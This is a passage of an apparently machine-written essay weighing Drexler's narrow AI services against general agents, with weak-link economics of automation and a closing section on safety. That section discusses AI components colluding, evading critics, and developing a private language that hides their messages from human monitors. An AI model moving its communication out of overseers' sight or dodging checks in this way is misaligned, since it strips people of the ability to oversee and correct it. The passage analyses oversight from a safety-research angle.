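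These precautions suit a system that answers separate questions better than a year-long project, in which the services need to remember their past work and know what the others are doing. Critics are also less independent if they all derive from the same general model, because they may share its blind spots or bad tendencies and fail in the same way even without communicating. Drexler noted in 2023 that developers can make copies of a model differ through training and prompts, but it is unclear how much difference this makes. During the port of Bun, copies of Claude found mistakes in one another's code. This is good evidence that a model can catch its own accidental errors, but little evidence about whether it would catch deliberate ones.

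Narrow systems can also do damage together without colluding. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and regulators concluded that automated trading had contributed. Each trading program was reacting to prices that the others were changing. Drexler accepts that combinations of services may behave unexpectedly, but he considers this easier to deal with than an agent that works against its operators.

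### People as coordinators

A company wouldn't need a broad AI to coordinate its narrow systems if people did that job. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep control of strategy anyway, because good strategic decisions matter more than fast ones, and a system that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options.

The main cost is time. Let *s* be the share of a project that AI services can do instantly, while people do the rest at the old pace. The project then takes 1 − *s* of its former time, so its speed rises by a factor of

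1 / (1 − *s*)

If the services do half the work, a project that used to take 100 days takes 50, and if they do 90 per cent, it takes 10.

But people also have to divide the work, explain it and check the results. If this adds 10 days, the project takes 20 days instead of 10, and the gain falls from ten times to five. Automating 99 per cent of the original work would then shorten the project only to 11 days, because coordination would still take 10. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls verification the ultimate weak link for a similar reason. Even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent that consists of essential human oversight limits total output.

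### The value of the last tasks

The formula makes the last tasks extremely valuable. Raising coverage from 90 to 95 per cent doubles a project's speed, as does raising it from zero to 50. If a collection of narrow services covers 90 per cent of a job and a general system covers 95, the general system finishes in half the time.

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares them to the weakest parts of a car, which limit its speed even though other parts could probably withstand 300 miles an hour.

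Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy. They ask how much output would grow if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and derive a factor of

[1 / (1 − *s*)]^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* is again an elasticity of substitution, but between different kinds of work. At *σ* = 0.5, this expression equals the simple formula. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which gives much smaller gains.

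| Share automated | Speed of one project | Output of the economy, *σ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times |

The two columns differ because they rest on different assumptions about the people whose work AI takes over. The project formula counts only the time the remaining work takes. Jones and Tonetti keep the amount of all other work fixed, so their figures leave out whatever the replaced workers do next and are probably too low for the long run.

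Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so by this formula unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited cognitive work, assumed to be a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19 per cent. These small gains fit the finding that AI tools greatly increased the amount of code programmers wrote but increased the number of releases far less.

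In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only once machines can do every task. If AI merely continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Other economists and commentators expect much faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. All of them can accept that tasks machines can't yet do hold back growth, and still disagree about how long that will last.

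Weak links favour general systems only if those systems can do the tasks that narrow ones can't. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still be doing for decades: calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, teaching a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate deal. A general language model might help with the deal, but it can't rewire a building. Erdil and Barnett likewise found a lot of physical work in research jobs. If the tasks that narrow software can't do are physical, a company gains little by replacing that software with a general model.

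### When partial automation is enough

A company can profit from automating only part of its work. Making a project ten times faster is an enormous gain, even if a rival could make it twenty times faster. The output of some tasks is also useful by itself. For example, a shipping company can act on a better weather forecast without automating anything else.

People may also do the remaining work better when they have more time for it. Gans and Goldfarb consider a worker with fixed hours who can spend the time a machine saves her on the tasks she still does. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, doing hers better raises the value of the machine's work, and her pay can rise.

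Li and colleagues go further and argue that partial automation is often the best choice even in the long run, especially for complex tasks. The water company could stop at a program that finds nine leaks in ten and send an engineer to listen for the rest. Narrow systems can therefore be worth a lot of money even if they never replace a whole occupation. They are least attractive to companies racing to finish long, varied projects, such as AI research, because each step left to a human delays the next.

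### Is the whole any safer?

If a collection of services can do everything that a general agent can, it also has the abilities that make a general agent dangerous. It can plan, persuade and break into computers, even if no single service can do all three. Drexler doesn't deny this, and writes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He adds that the services would make such agents easier to build and could help people who want to do harm.

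The operators of a collection of narrow systems can test each part separately, limit the information it has, and read the messages that pass between parts, whereas a single model does much of its planning inside a network that nobody can fully interpret. Reading the messages helps only while people can understand them, and parts trained together for speed might develop a private language, as some negotiating programs did.

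Most of these precautions work just as well when the parts are copies of one general model. Narrow parts add protection if a single part fails or is stolen. For example, a thief could use a general model deployed to detect leaks from the sound of pipes for many other tasks, which a narrow leak detector would not allow.

A narrow system can also be dangerous on its own. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits, because a chain needs all of its links and someone who wants to cause damage has to break only one. He gives the example of a criminal using a system that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A collection of narrow systems that lacked the last tenth of the abilities an economy needs might add only modestly to growth while already containing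 everything such an attack requires.

The safest arrangement is probably for narrow systems to do the specialised work and people to join the parts together, since the combined system then can't pursue a long plan without someone noticing. Competition also puts this arrangement under the most pressure. In the 100-day project, the 10 days that people spent dividing and checking the work were half of all the time that remained. A company that cut those 10 days would finish twice as fast as a rival that kept them.
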